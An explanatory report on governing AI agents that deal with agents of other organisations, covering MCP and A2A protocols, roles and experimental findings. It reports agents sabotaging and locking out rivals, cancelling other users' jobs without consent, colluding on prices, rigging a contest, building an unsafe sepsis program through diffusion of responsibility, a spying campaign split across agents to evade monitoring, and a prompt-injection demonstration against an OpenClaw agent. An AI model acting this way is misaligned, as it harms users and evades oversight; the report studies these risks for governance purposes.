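# Governing AI agents that interact across organisations: when it is needed, what it covers and who is responsible

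## AI agents, the organisations behind them and how they meet

An AI agent is a system that uses a language model to plan, act through tools, observe the result and repeat. Companies use agents to write software, answer customers and extract information from documents, while consumers use them to make bookings and run errands online. Most agents work on their owner's systems. Some now deal with agents that belong to other people and firms, and then no single owner can see or control everything that happens. Governing agents that interact means deciding what they may do to and with one another, how anyone can check it, and who is responsible for the outcome.

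### What an agent is

Suppose a furniture maker needs oak boards and gives the job to an AI agent. The agent's language model takes in text and produces text, so it starts by writing a plan to ask three timber mills for a price. Software around the model turns its next output into a request to a mill's website and feeds the reply back to the model as new text. The model compares the price with the budget and writes the next step. This loop repeats until the order is placed or the budget turns out to be too small. *Risks and controls for multi-agent systems* (Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues, 2026), a study funded by the Australian government, calls the software that runs this loop the harness. The other software, which gives the model its tools, files and memory, is the scaffold.

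They treat the loop as the test of what counts as an agent. A program that sends one question to a model and prints the answer has no loop, so it is not an agent. Chess engines and self-driving cars do have one, but each handles a single kind of task, whereas an agent built on a language model can handle tasks as different as checking timber prices and filling in tax forms.

The *Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI* (2026), guidance from Singapore's Infocomm Media Development Authority (IMDA), says there is no consensus on how to define an agent. More usefully, it separates two properties that people often confuse. An agent's action-space is the range of things its tools and permissions let it do. Its autonomy is how far it can decide for itself how to reach its goal. The oak-buying agent could have a lot of autonomy but a small action-space if it could choose to approach any mill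 but couldn't make payments.

Reid and colleagues define a multi-agent system as several agents that can affect what the others do or know. The agents can have different owners, and they can share the same design, so ten running copies of the same agent, each with its own task and context, count as ten agents. When a firm rents an agent from a vendor, Reid and colleagues count the firm and the vendor as jointly deploying a single agent.

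### How agents meet

The simplest way for agents from different organisations to meet is by direct message. *A2A v1.0* (Ghumare, 2026), a guide for software builders, describes a planning agent that asks another vendor's agent to work out a driving route. The two agents have had no earlier contact, and the second sends back the route when it has finished.

An agent can also call another agent as a tool, much as it would call a calculator. Commercial coding agents do this when they start worker agents on separate parts of a job and collect the results.

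Agents can interact without sending each other messages. For example, two colleagues each have an assistant agent with access to the team calendar. One agent moves a meeting to Thursday, and the other reads the changed calendar and rebooks a train. This meets the definition of a multi-agent system because the first agent's action changed what the second one did.

Agents can also affect one another through prices in a shared market, much as they do through calendar entries. If ten sellers each use an agent on the same online marketplace, and every agent reads the listed prices before setting its own, each agent's output becomes input for the others, even if the sellers have never heard of one another.

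### What a protocol settles, and what it leaves open

Agents from different makers need a common format to exchange anything directly. The two most discussed protocols are the Model Context Protocol (MCP), which connects an agent to tools and data, and the Agent2Agent Protocol (A2A), which connects an agent to other agents. Anthropic released MCP in November 2024 (McCaffrey, *MCP Graduates to Enterprise Infrastructure*, 2026), and Google published A2A in April 2025. The Agentic AI Foundation now hosts both protocols, after A2A joined in August 2026 (A2A Protocol, *A New Chapter for A2A*, 2026).

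With MCP, developers don't have to write a new connection for every tool. A company that wants agents to use its stock database puts an MCP server in front of it. The server provides data, prompt templates, and functions that the model can run. These are all in a standard form, so any application with an MCP client can use them.

According to Ghumare, A2A standardises four objects. An agent card is a file, usually at a fixed place on the organisation's own web domain, that gives the agent's name, provider, skills, address and login requirements. A task is a unit of work with an identifying number and a status, such as working, completed or rejected. Messages carry text, files or structured data, and an artifact is whatever the task produced. A2A Protocol's *Agent2Agent (A2A) Protocol Specification* describes agents as cooperating "without needing access to each other's internal state, memory,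 or tools". This suits companies that guard their methods, but it also means that a firm whose agent delegates work sees a card, a task number and a series of statuses, and very little of how the other side arrived at its answer.

Organisations that use a common format still have to decide whether to trust each other. Under A2A, an organisation can sign its agent card, which lets a client confirm that the card came from the domain it names. But a dishonest mill can also sign its card. *Agent Identity and Task-Based Access Control* (2026), from AGNTCY, a project that builds identity software for agents, likewise separates checking where a credential came from and deciding to trust whoever issued it.

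The message format also doesn't show whether an agent has the authority to act. When the furniture maker's agent sends the mill a correctly formatted order for 40,000 dollars' worth of oak, the mill can't tell from the format whether the furniture maker allowed it to spend that much. A2A does let an agent pause mid-task to ask for authorisation, and the request can travel back along a chain of agents until it reaches a person who can decide. The specification leaves it to others to define what the resulting permission covers, how long it lasts and how it can be withdrawn. AGNTCY, which points this out, has a product for this gap, but it quotes the specification's own text. The cloud data company Eon ran into a related problem when it used A2A inside its own assistant. Its account, the Agentic AI Foundation's *What We Learned Putting A2A Into Production* (August 2026), reports that the protocol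 does not carry the identity of the person who asked the question.

The Model Context Protocol (MCP) has the same limit. Its specification requires developers to get the user's explicit consent before an agent uses a tool, but states that MCP "cannot enforce these security principles at the protocol level". The July 2026 version goes further. SecurityWeek's *New Enterprise-Ready MCP Specification Brings New Security Challenges* describes it as shifting critical security responsibilities from the protocol to developers and platform operators. Trust and authority have to come from outside the protocol, because a message format is not meant to supply them.

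### Who stands behind an agent

The oak purchase involves more parties than the two firms. A model developer trained the language model. An agent developer built the harness, chose the tools and wrote the standing instructions. The agent developer may also be the model developer, as with Anthropic, which trains the Claude models and makes the coding agent Claude Code, or it may be a small firm that has never trained a model. The furniture maker is the deployer, the organisation that puts the agent to work and sets its task and permissions. The user is the employee in the workshop who types in what is needed. If the deal goes through an online timber exchange, the exchange's operator is the platform, the party that runs the place or service through which agents of several owners meet. A joiner who has no agent, but pays more for oak because other people's agents have bid up the price, is an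 affected third party.

The principal is the person or organisation an agent acts for, in this example the furniture maker. The counterparty is the agent or organisation on the other side, here the mill. Delegation means that a principal passes a task and some authority to an agent, or that one agent passes them to another, as when the buying agent gives another agent the job of finding a haulier.

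The roles are easier to define than to identify in practice. Vendors also use "platform" for services that host or help build agents, such as OpenAI Presence, but a company that hosts one customer's agent does not necessarily run a place where many agents meet. A consumer who installs OpenClaw, an open-source personal agent, is principal, deployer and user at once, and has no compliance department to consult. In May 2026, after feedback from more than 60 companies, IMDA revised its map of the supply chain to separate platform providers from system providers and app developers. Guidance and law then have the harder task of dividing duties among these parties.

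### What an organisation can already do about its own agent

The controls for a single agent are reasonably familiar. IMDA's guidance starts with access. A deployer can let the buying agent read the stock database but not change it, and block it from the payroll. Guardrails are checks that run before, during or after an action. They can catch unsafe instructions or actions that do not fit what the user wanted. A human can approve important steps, such as a payment above a set amount or the deletion of a database. Before release, the deployer tests whether the agent completes its tasks, follows policy and uses its tools properly. After release, the deployer widens use gradually and logs what the agent does.

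These controls are far from perfect. IMDA acknowledges that continuous human oversight of every agent workflow becomes impractical at scale, and it warns of automation bias, people's tendency to approve what a machine proposes without enough scrutiny. Reid and colleagues point readers to similar guidance from the Australian Signals Directorate and the software security group OWASP, and say that governing even one agent is not a solved problem.

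Not every organisation looks much beyond the model when assessing an agent's risks. *Governing agentic AI* (Russo and Choi, 2026) reviewed reports that 31 organisations filed under the Hiroshima AI Process, a G7 code of conduct for developers of advanced AI. Of the 26 that build or deploy agents, 20 described specific practices for identifying agent risks, but only 8 described assessments that cover the agent's tools, data, connected systems and surrounding workflow as well as the model. An organisation that assesses only the model is poorly placed to notice risks from someone else's agent.

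### How often agents actually interact

AI agents meet less often, at least by design, than one would expect from the publicity for agent protocols. Reid and colleagues consulted people from online marketplaces, insurers, financial firms and agent start-ups in the first half of 2026. They found that organisations had several agents but were not building systems that explicitly connected them. Coding was the exception, because coding agents start worker agents of their own. Customer-facing agents did narrow, high-volume work under strict limits. When one of these passed a query to a specialist agent, it usually handed over the whole conversation once, with no back-and-forth, and often only one agent was active at a time.

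This evidence is thin on its own. The study's acknowledgements list ten people for the consultations, and it describes its findings as a snapshot of a fast-moving market. IMDA, by contrast, states that agentic systems commonly have multiple agents set up to work together, though much of the disagreement is probably about what to count. IMDA includes simple sequences in which one agent's output becomes the next one's input, while Reid and colleagues give such hand-offs little weight because they leave the agents so little room to affect each other in unexpected ways.

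The OECD's interviews with practitioners in 25 organisations across 11 countries are a better check. *Putting agentic AI systems to work* (Rendtorff-Smith and Harayama, 2026) reports that agentic AI was moving rapidly beyond pilot projects, but no organisation had deployed it with unrestricted autonomy, and many required a human to review or approve the work at fixed points. A more detailed Korean summary of the same research, Park's *OECD, 25개 조직 인터뷰로 본 에이전틱 AI 도입 현황* (2026), lists software development among the most frequently mentioned uses. It also says some participants had multi-agent systems that organise a company's internal knowledge, which suggests that deliberately connecting agents inside a firm is not quite as rare as the Australian consultations implied. It mentions supply-chain coordination between companies only at the trial stage.

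The OECD team approached 74 organisations, of which 25 took part, nine of them Japanese. It selected organisations already working on agentic AI, so percentages from this sample should not be applied to organisations in general. But if even these keen adopters are only testing connections between companies, the average firm is unlikely to be ahead of them.

Later news from the year fits this picture. In November, *Agent2Agent Protocol (A2A)* (Rijo, 2026) counted 5 users of A2A among 22 AI firms. Ghumare's much higher figure of more than 150 organisations refers to those that support the protocol, and support can mean no more than a logo on a web page. Large industrial firms do include some real users. *Siemens Runs Its Own A2A Agent* (Lane, 2026), part of a series on companies that publish agent cards, documents one. Siemens's published card shows that outside agents could find its agent,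 but not how many do business with it. Eon's deployment connected agents within a single company's product.

Connections from agents to tools are much further along. Forkast, a trade news site, reported in July 2026 that more than 10,000 public MCP servers were active, and cited a survey in which 41 percent of software organisations ran MCP in limited or broad production. So the typical agent in late 2026 has many tools but few, if any, planned interactions with agents outside its own organisation.

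Agents from different organisations also meet without anyone planning it. Reid and colleagues observed that consumers' agents were starting to use services that companies had built for human customers. A firm whose customer-service agent answers one of these has joined a multi-agent system, perhaps without knowing it. Surveys of what organisations build will miss such encounters, because the firm can truthfully say that it has not connected its agent to any other. No one has a good count of them. It would therefore be a mistake to put off thinking about rules because deliberate connections are scarce, though their scarcity is a good reason to doubt anyone who claims long experience with them.

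This report asks when an interaction between agents needs rules beyond those each organisation applies to its own agent. The answer depends largely on whether one organisation governs all the agents, several organisations have accepted common rules, or nobody has authority over the whole interaction. The report also asks what the rules should say about identity, authority, conduct, records and the power to stop an agent, who must carry them out, and who is responsible for harm when every agent followed its instructions.

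## Why checking each agent separately is not enough

Suppose ten furniture makers each have a buying agent on the same timber exchange, and each firm has restricted and tested its agent as the guidance on single agents recommends. Every agent is instructed to reserve a lot of oak at each mill, compare the prices, buy the cheapest lot and release the others. Three mills have five lots each, which is enough for all ten firms. But the first five agents reserve all fifteen lots, and the other five find none available. No agent has overspent or broken a rule. A firm that tested its agent alone would have seen three reservations, one purchase and two releases, as it intended.

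### The argument and its premises

Cases like this support an argument for governing interactions as well as agents, for example by limiting how many lots a buyer can reserve at once. Agents that each pass their owners' checks can cause harm together, and checking one agent at a time does not reveal that harm.

The conclusion doesn't quite follow, because the owners might be able to solve the problem separately. A furniture maker could tell its agent to reserve one lot at a time. But the firm would then risk losing the cheapest oak to competitors whose agents still reserved three, so no firm has much reason to go first. The argument therefore also needs the premise that owners acting separately lack the power or the incentive to remove the harm. Reid and colleagues take this view when they warn of failures that "no single organisation's controls can reach".

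A group of agents can be unsafe even if each agent is safe on its own. A property is compositional if a group has it whenever every member has it. Staying within budget is compositional, since ten agents that each keep to their budgets can't together spend more than the ten budgets combined. Leaving enough oak for everyone else is not compositional, because purchases that would each leave enough can together use up the supply. Anderson, in *Lessons from Recent Multi-Agent Safety Incidents*, argues that many properties that matter for safety are not compositional. A group may resist correction even though each member accepts it, and it may have dangerous abilities that no member has.

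Before there was much evidence from current agents, researchers had argued that checking each agent separately is not enough. *Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI* (Hammond et al., 2025) sorts the ways groups of agents fail into miscoordination, conflict and collusion. These categories describe what the agents do to one another, but classifying failures by where the fault lies is more useful for deciding whether single-agent checks are enough.

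### Three kinds of failure

Suppose a mill's agent misreads its stock and offers 40 boards when there are only four. The furniture maker's agent accepts the offer, promises a customer a table and hires a lorry. This is a passed-on error. The other agents made the mistake more expensive, but a better check on the mill's agent would have prevented all of it.

How far such an error travels also depends on the agent that receives it. Anthropic's *Patterns and problems in emerging multiagent systems* (2026) includes an experiment in which an agent had to choose between options, such as two routes, that it couldn't observe. It relied on reports from four scripted scouts, one of which lied at a fixed rate. The reports overlapped, so an attentive agent could have caught the liar by comparing them, but nobody told the agent that a scout might be unreliable. As the lies became more frequent, the share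 of correct routing decisions fell to 62 percent for the Sonnet models, while Mythos 5 stayed near 85 percent. (Sonnet, Opus and Mythos are lines of Anthropic's Claude models, and Mythos is the most capable.)

The oak shortage is an interaction failure. Nobody could find the fault by inspecting a single agent, because each agent would have been harmless if it had been the only one using the exchange. Such failures are the main reason for governing interactions between agents.

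Agents that run on the same model can also fail in the same way, which is called a shared-model failure. In one of Anthropic's experiments, 30 agents started work on a computer game at the same moment, and 18 of them created a code branch with the same name, "mvp-game-loop". Duplicate names are only a nuisance, but such uniformity is more serious when agents set prices, where Anthropic found that they could collude without exchanging messages, or when they all draw on one resource.

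These kinds of failure can be hard to tell apart, as a flooded job queue shows. Anthropic asked agents to manage job queues on a system with limited bandwidth and gave them no other way to coordinate. The agents soon set up programs that asked for a slot 30 times a second. In one run they made 2.4 million job requests and the system accepted 117, or about one in 20,000. Anthropic presents this as a failure of conformity, and every agent did adopt the same tactic. But repeated asking benefits each agent separately, so a mixture of models might also have flooded the queue, perhaps more slowly. Anthropic doesn't report a run with mixed models that would settle the question. A cap on requests would help in either case, but using more varied models would help only if uniformity caused the flooding.

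### Agents that are competent alone and fail together

In one experiment, Anthropic gave three copies of a model incompatible tasks. Each copy had to rewrite the same software in a different programming language, and none had been told about the others. Each run lasted four hours, and Anthropic ran the experiment 120 times with each model. With every model tested, the copies began to sabotage one another. They shut one another out of the system, stopped one another's programs and disguised their own work as someone else's.

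The endings varied widely by model. Anthropic counted a run as a truce if all three agents agreed on a way out, as settled by force if one locked out the rest, and as settled by passivity if all but one gave up. Mythos 5 runs ended in a truce 98 percent of the time, while most runs with the older Sonnet 4.6 and Opus 4.6 ended by force or never settled.

This supports the argument less than it first appears to, because every agent was willing to commit sabotage, even though the conflict in instructions arose only between agents. A developer could test for that willingness by running one agent against a scripted rival, and an agent that showed it would have failed.

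Another Anthropic experiment better supports the argument that checking each agent separately is not enough. Groups of four agents chose between two options, such as two job candidates or two properties. The facts known to all four agents favoured the wrong option. Each agent also knew facts that the others did not, and these showed which option was right, so the group had to pool them. The agents discussed the choice and then voted, 400 times for each model. A single agent given all the facts chose correctly almost every time. Groups of Mythos 5 agents did so about 85 percent of the time, and groups of the other models between 17 and 36 percent, which is worse than choosing at random.

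Here the same model passes when it works alone but fails in a group, and there is no misconduct for an ordinary check to catch. Groups of people fail at this kind of task for much the same reason: their discussion focuses on what everyone already knows.

### One agent for everyone, or one each

The four agents in Anthropic's voting experiment had a common aim, but agents that belong to different people often don't. Paliskara, Namchittai and Lampinen (2026) tested this situation in *Worse Together*. They built four simulated environments in which several users want things from one limited resource. In one version, a single agent, the coordinator, served every user. In another, each user had their own agent, and the agents could message one another. In a third, the agents were separate and could not send messages.

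The study covered 77 scenarios, most run 20 times in each version, with up to five models from Anthropic, OpenAI and Alibaba. The researchers chose requests that current models can handle individually, so any difference between the versions would come mainly from coordination. The coordinator did better than the separate agents in all four environments. The table gives the results for Claude Opus 5 when the separate agents could exchange messages.

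| What the users shared | One agent for all | One agent each | What helped the separate agents |
|---|---|---|---|
| An overnight computing budget (4 to 16 researchers) | 64% of the best possible value | 30% | A lead agent told to rank jobs by value, which beat the coordinator with 4 or 8 users but not with 16 |
| A queue for merging code before a deadline (4 users) | 92% of the best possible value | 81% | Telling every agent the release manager's priorities: about 97% |
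| A full clinic calendar (17 to 52 agents) | 84% of urgent patients booked in time and displaced patients rebooked | 71% | Stricter booking instructions for every agent: 95% |
| A group food order or trip booking (4 to 16 users) | Kept one user's special request about twice as often as separate agents did | | Blocking checkout until the agent had read its messages: rescued 73% of failed runs, against 46% for simply trying again |

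The gap had different causes. In the computing budget test, many agents in large groups did nothing. As groups grew from four agents to sixteen, the share that ever acted fell from 82 to 25 percent for OpenAI's GPT-5.6-sol and from 66 to 10 percent for Claude Sonnet 5. Some of the agents that did act put their own interests first. GPT and Qwen agents stopped or shrank other users' jobs without consent 3.9 to 7.1 times per run, while Opus 5 agents never did.

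Group performance is an incomplete measure of whether an interaction went well. The group usually scored higher in runs with those takeovers than in runs of the same scenario without them, but some users lost work they had never agreed to give up. A rule against cancelling other people's jobs would protect those users but might lower the group's score.

The group orders went wrong mostly because of timing. When a user asked for something particular, such as only a side dish, that user's agent would pass the request to the agent placing the order. The message had been sent in 94 to 99 percent of completed orders, but the ordering agent had read it before paying in only 47 to 67 percent. Each agent could still have passed a separate test of whether it sends and follows requests correctly.

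In the clinic, Opus 5 agents handled 70 percent of cases when they could message one another directly, compared with 81 percent when they relied on shared patient notes and the calendar. In scenarios where facts about a patient arrived in pieces, some agent had all the relevant facts by the end in 80 percent of the cases that Opus 5 missed, but no agent used them to book the patient.

No single remedy worked in every case. Appointing a lead agent improved the sharing of the computing budget, but letting only a lead agent check out improved group orders no more than simply rerunning the task. In the game-building experiment, Anthropic made one agent a chief executive who assigned work to the rest, and the games were as bad as before. These results suggest that rules should fit the particular interaction, and that a general instruction to cooperate is unlikely to help much.

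### When no agent is responsible for the whole

Even when agents share an owner and a goal, each may leave a danger for another to deal with. In *AI Organizations can be more effective but less aligned than individual agents*, Shen, Zhu and colleagues (2026) compared single agents with teams on 12 consulting and software tasks and found that the teams behaved less ethically. Srinivasan, Matthews and colleagues (2026) investigated why in *Aligning AI Teams*.

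Their main task was to build a program that decides which intensive-care patients to treat for sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. Treatment cost $4,000 per patient and discharge $500, and a missed case was fatal. Under the instructions, the program had to catch at least 95 percent of sepsis cases and keep the average cost to $1,000 per patient. No program could do both, so whoever built it had to choose between saving lives and staying within budget. Of 100 test patients, 28 had sepsis, so the program had to treat at least 27 of them to meet the safety goal. Even without treating anyone unnecessarily, that would cost an average of $1,445 per patient.

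In one version, a single agent did the whole job. In the other, a project-manager agent split the job into eight parts and gave each to a coding agent. The researchers ran each version about 30 times with each of five Claude models. With Mythos Preview, the share of sepsis cases caught was 59 percentage points lower for the teams' programs than for the single agent's. The gap was 36 points for Opus 4.7 and 35 for Opus 4.6, but only about 5 for Opus 4.1 and 1 for Sonnet 4.6.

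The researchers then had another Claude model read the transcripts for signs of diffusion of responsibility. Psychologists use this term for when each bystander at an emergency leaves it to the others to help. The model checked whether any agent tested the finished program on real data, whether any noticed that it would harm patients, and whether any then tried to fix it. In the researchers' example, Mythos Preview's teams did all three less than the single agent. Across the models, these behaviours statistically accounted for 84 percent of the safety gap.

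Eight coding agents can each follow a sensible instruction and still produce a program that lets patients die. Checking each agent separately is not enough to prevent this, because an agent that keeps to its part of a job is usually doing what its developer trained it to do. An agent that rewrote everyone else's work would cause other problems.

Having the agents review one another's work did not reliably close the gap, even when the reviewers were told to look for safety problems. Neither did telling all eight coding agents that each was personally responsible for the safety of the whole project. The best remedy was to name one of them as safety lead, with authority to change any file, and to have the project manager write down the safety requirements before dividing the job. With both measures, the teams' results were about as safe as the single agent's for every model. Making one agent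 responsible for safety seems to work better than making all of them responsible.

The evidence for this explanation was weaker on other tasks. In a second task, building a news recommender that should avoid misinformation, diffusion of responsibility consistently accounted for part of the gap with only one of the five models. Naming a lead and writing down the requirements still helped most, though they left a gap of 8 points for Opus 4.6. On ten consulting tasks, Opus 4.1 showed a clear gap, Opus 4.7 showed some gap and the other models showed smaller ones. All the models came from Anthropic, so it is too early to assume the 84 percent figure applies to AI agents in general.

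### What a test of one agent can reveal

Single-agent checks can sometimes find these problems. A furniture maker can build a mock exchange, fill it with nine copies of its own buying agent and watch the oak run out. This tests the interaction, even though only one firm runs it. But the firm has to guess how many competitors there will be, which models they use and what instructions they have, and its competitors have good reasons not to tell it.

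Ordinary tests of one agent are a poor substitute for testing several together. Mythos Preview had the largest gap of any model on the sepsis task and the smallest, 3 points, on the news recommender. A firm that knew how the model behaved alone, and even how a team of them behaved on one of these tasks, could not have predicted the team's result on the other. Anderson found hardly any tests with several agents in the documents that developers publish about new models. The exceptions were a simulated vending-machine business in which agents compete and some basic tests for Claude Opus 5.

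Monitoring agents one at a time after release has the same weakness. In Anderson's example, a hacking group that Anthropic exposed in November 2025 had split a spying campaign into harmless-looking pieces and given them to separate Claude agents. Each piece could pass inspection because the pieces were harmful only in combination.

### Objections

One objection to the claim that well-checked agents cause harm together is that better models will solve the problem. This objection has some force. In Anthropic's tests, Mythos 5 almost always reached a truce, pooled facts far better than the other models and was harder to fool. A sceptic can reasonably say that the worst results come from models that firms will soon stop using.

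But greater ability does not bring steady improvement. On the sepsis task, the three more capable models had much larger gaps than the other two. Mythos Preview and Mythos 5 sometimes ended the conflict over the software by locking the others out, and only later reversed this and agreed to a truce. A more capable agent can use force more quickly, and a different owner might not get its work back. When Anthropic had groups of agents build a game, Opus 4.8 and Mythos Preview avoided the clashing edits of earlier models largely by not working on the same files. Agents that must share one calendar or one budget can't avoid conflict this way. Sonnet 5, a newer model, shared files and finished the work.

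A truce isn't always what the owners wanted either. In several runs, Mythos 5 agents working in three programming languages agreed to hold a contest between the languages and let the winner keep the software. The Rust agent looked for measures that would seem neutral but favour Rust. The losers then gave up the tasks their users had set. If those users had been separate firms, two of them would have lost a contract because of a contest they had never heard of, under rules a rival's agent had helped write.

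Better models also do not change the incentives firms face. *When AIs Become Unruly Swarms* (Bariach, 2026, written with Harry Law) describes a hundred fishing boats that receive a warning about whales. Ninety turn back, ten carry on and return with the catch, and next time fewer captains heed the warning. Similarly, a firm whose agent reserves only the oak it needs may lose to a firm whose agent takes everything. The analogy is not evidence, but it explains why a market could reward badly behaved agents even if well-behaved ones were easy to build.

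These experiments are simulations, and the researchers built conflict into them. The computing budget was always too small, the sepsis goals were impossible to meet together, and the agents at the job queue had no other way to coordinate. Language models helped write the *Worse Together* scenarios, and a Claude model judged whether agents had consented to lose their jobs, but its judgments weren't checked against human ones. The experiments show that the harm can happen but not how often it does, so the 59-point gap is not an estimate of what a hospital should expect.

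Some evidence comes from outside the laboratory. Anthropic based its experiment with incompatible tasks on behaviour it had seen in real use. Anthropic's *The political economy of multi-agent governance* (2026) lists five ways groups can fail even when each member acts sensibly: overuse of a shared resource, proliferation of rules, poor coordination, information cascades (in which each member follows those before it) and free riding. The company had observed four of them among its own agents, which work in teams of a few to several thousand. In a more serious case, OpenAI's agents breached the AI company Hugging Face, and Anderson reports that one agent gave its peers' actions as a reason to continue. But in each of these cases the agents ran on one company's models, and mostly under one company's control. Planned dealings between different firms' agents are still so rare that nobody can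 say how often they go wrong.

**Many of these failures come from the ordinary unreliability of individual agents.** Even when they work alone, agents make things up, lose track of long tasks and stop too early. If that explains the poor results, the agents should not have passed their checks, and better checks would fix the problem.

The coordinator in *Worse Together* runs on the same model as the separate agents and has the same weaknesses, so its results can be used to estimate how much of the agents' shortfall comes from those weaknesses. With the computing budget, separate Opus 5 agents fell 70 points short of the best possible result and the coordinator fell 36 points short, so about half of the shortfall would have occurred even with a coordinator. For Sonnet 5, the figures are 88 and 68 points, or about three quarters. These estimates are rough because a coordinator also has more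 to keep track of than an agent with one user, but they suggest that a firm with a mediocre agent should fix the agent first.

The clinic case also supports this objection. Much of the problem there was that agents offered urgent patients a later date or a place on a waiting list. The remedy was a set of instructions to each agent, which any clinic could write on its own. With these instructions, the separate agents did better than the coordinator had done without them. But the objection doesn't explain every failure. In the vote on pooled facts, a single agent with all the facts was almost perfect, so nearly all of the failure came from splitting the facts among four agents.

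**One owner can fix much of this alone.** This objection challenges the premise that separate owners lack the power or the incentive to remove the harm. It is largely right where one organisation runs all the agents, because that organisation can name a safety lead, set priorities and reorganise the work until it goes well. Organising agents well can also improve results a great deal. In *The New Science of Managing Agents*, Lattimer, Chong and colleagues (2026) tested OpenAI's GPT-6.1 Sol on 23 hard mathematics problems. Agents working independently solved 35 percent, a team of four solved 57 percent, and a team that worked in planned phases solved 78 percent.

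All these remedies require someone who can give orders to every agent. Paliskara and colleagues acknowledge that a team lead may not be available when agents from different users encounter each other. The ten furniture makers could not appoint one of their buying agents to supervise the rest, because no firm would let a competitor's agent change its orders. The timber exchange could limit reservations without anyone's permission, much as the simulated ordering system blocked checkout until an agent had read its messages. If the agents had approached the mills directly, the firms and the mills would have had to agree on a limit themselves.

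## When interacting agents need shared rules

Only someone with power over every buyer, such as the timber exchange, can limit how much oak each one reserves. It therefore helps to know who could enforce a rule on all the agents in a group before working out what rules they need.

### The least governance that two agents share

Reid and colleagues' framework sorts interactions by their minimum common governance, the least governance that binds any two of the agents involved. They define governance as the standing arrangements through which a principal directs, restricts and oversees its agents and stays accountable for them. A firm applies the criterion by taking each pair of agents that can affect each other and asking which rules both must follow and who can enforce them. The pair with the least in common sets the level for the whole system. If one of a firm's twenty agents deals with an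 outsider's agent, the firm can't assume that its internal rules cover everything that happens.

The criterion produces three settings. In the single-organisation setting, which Reid and colleagues call singular governance, one organisation governs every agent in the interaction and can change or stop any of them. In the shared-framework setting (their term is federated governance), several organisations each govern their own agents under common rules that all of them have accepted. In the open setting (also called open environments), each organisation governs its own agents, but nobody has authority over all the agents, and no owner can assume that the others follow the same rules. Courts and regulators can still pursue the owners, usually long after the agents have finished interacting.

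A shared framework has a contractual part and a technical part. The contractual part covers what the participants promise, who pays for losses and how they settle disputes. The technical part includes message formats, identity checks and monitoring. The participants can write the rules together, or a marketplace can set them as its terms of entry. Reid and colleagues compare such a framework with the one used in international aviation. A flight from Sydney to Singapore involves two national regulators and two air traffic control systems, but it is routine because both countries follow the framework of the International Civil Aviation Organization.

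| Setting | What trust rests on | Who can act | Which failures are new |
|---|---|---|---|
| Single-organisation | Direct knowledge of each agent and its set-up | The organisation, on every agent | Errors and false beliefs spread among the firm's own agents; the group behaves in ways no single agent does |
| Shared-framework | The common agreement and whoever runs it | Each organisation, on its own agent; the framework, on what passes between agents | Agents bluff, collude or overuse a shared resource; two firms use one word in different senses |
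| Open | Whatever an agent can verify, which may be nothing | Each organisation, on its own agent; beyond that, only voluntary joint efforts | One party poses as many; harmful content spreads between agents that never deal directly; habits form that no owner chose |

An agent in the open setting is also exposed to every failure from the other two settings. An earlier Australian study, the Department of Industry, Science and Resources' *Risk analysis techniques for governed LLM-based multiagent systems* (2025), identified six ways agents can fail together even within one environment.

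The AI Village, a public experiment by the non-profit Sage, shows what a single owner can do about such failures. Its agents run on models from several companies, but Sage operates all of them. Reid and colleagues report that in mid-2025 an agent running OpenAI's o3 invented a contact list of 93 people. Another agent, asked to look up the list, created an empty file with a matching name, and the rest treated the file as proof that the list existed. Four agents searched for the list for four days, although people kept telling them it didn't exist, until a person stepped in and ended the search. After months of similar inventions, Sage banned o3 from the Village, which it could do without another company's consent.

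### One insurer in three settings

Suppose a car insurer has three claims agents of its own. The first reads the documents that customers send, the second decides what the policy covers, and the third arranges payment. The first agent summarises a claim in a paragraph and leaves out the date of the accident, so the second assumes the accident happened on the day of the claim. The customer had bought better cover between those two dates, and the insurer pays too much.

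The insurer can fix this alone. Reid and colleagues recommend that agents exchange a fixed form instead of free text. For claims, they suggest fields such as the policy number, incident date and amount. An empty date field would then hold up the claim until someone filled it in. The insurer can impose the form on all three agents, test them together and switch them off if the errors continue.

Now the insurer signs a contract with a repair firm, whose agent sends quotes and books the work. The insurer's agent marks a quote "authorised" to mean that the firm may take the door apart to inspect it. The repair firm's agent treats the word as permission to do the whole repair and orders a new door. A fixed form doesn't prevent this, because each agent used the field as its own firm defines it. The repair firm also earns more from a bigger job, so its agent may ask for more hours than the work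 needs.

In this shared-framework setting, the insurer can't rewrite the other agent's instructions, and it can read that agent's logs only if the contract allows it. But the two firms can agree on what "authorised" means, allow a period for cancelling orders and name someone to settle disputes.

Finally, a customer tells a personal agent to get a claim paid. The agent logs in to the insurer's website with the customer's password and describes a dented car door to the insurer's service agent. As far as the insurer knows, it is dealing with a person. When the service agent rejects the claim, the personal agent rewords the description and tries again, perhaps forty times overnight, until the service agent accepts a version. By then the description may no longer match the accident, and the customer may not have read it.

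The customer accepted the insurer's terms of use, but that alone doesn't create a shared framework. Reid and colleagues place customers' agents in that setting if the customers have agreed to the business's terms and the business can trust them to comply. They place unidentified customers, and identified ones who can't be relied on to comply, in the open setting. The insurer wrote its terms for people, and even if it added a rule that customers must declare their agents, it couldn't tell who was obeying. It may be able to recover the money from the customer later, but its agent has to decide the claim without knowing what it is dealing with.

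The insurer can therefore control only its own side. Reid and colleagues list claims processing among the jobs for which a firm can restrict an agent by giving it few tools and a narrow goal, and by treating all its inputs as untrusted. The insurer could limit the number of attempts per accident, let its agent collect facts and pay small claims, and send everything else to staff.

### How a firm can cross the boundary without deciding to

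The insurer's software, permissions and policies stayed the same when customers began sending agents instead of typing claims themselves. Reid and colleagues warn that a firm expecting human customers or suppliers may therefore place itself in the single-organisation setting by mistake.

This is in tension with their claim that a firm enters the shared-framework or open setting by choosing to operate there. The insurer chose to put an agent behind a public web page, but it may have done so before any of its customers had agents. It is safer to treat any agent the public can reach as in the open setting from its first day.

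Asking visitors to identify themselves won't solve the problem. Even if the insurer offered separate entrances for people and agents, an undeclared agent could still use the one for people. Websites have traditionally tried to keep programs out with CAPTCHAs, puzzles meant to be easy for people and hard for software, but capable agents increasingly solve them.

Walmart uses agents from the company Pactum to negotiate with its suppliers, and so far people have negotiated for the suppliers. If a supplier quietly gave that job to an agent, the two companies would still have an agreement, but its terms might not suit a negotiation between agents.

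A counterparty can also lead an agent out of the setting its owner planned, for example by sending a link and asking it to continue the conversation on another service. In a demonstration by the security company Zenity Labs, planted instructions caused an OpenClaw agent to set up a new chat connection and accept messages through it from an attacker's Telegram bot. The insurer can guard against this by listing the services its agent may connect to and blocking all others.

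### Why the number of agents, their autonomy and the stakes are separate questions

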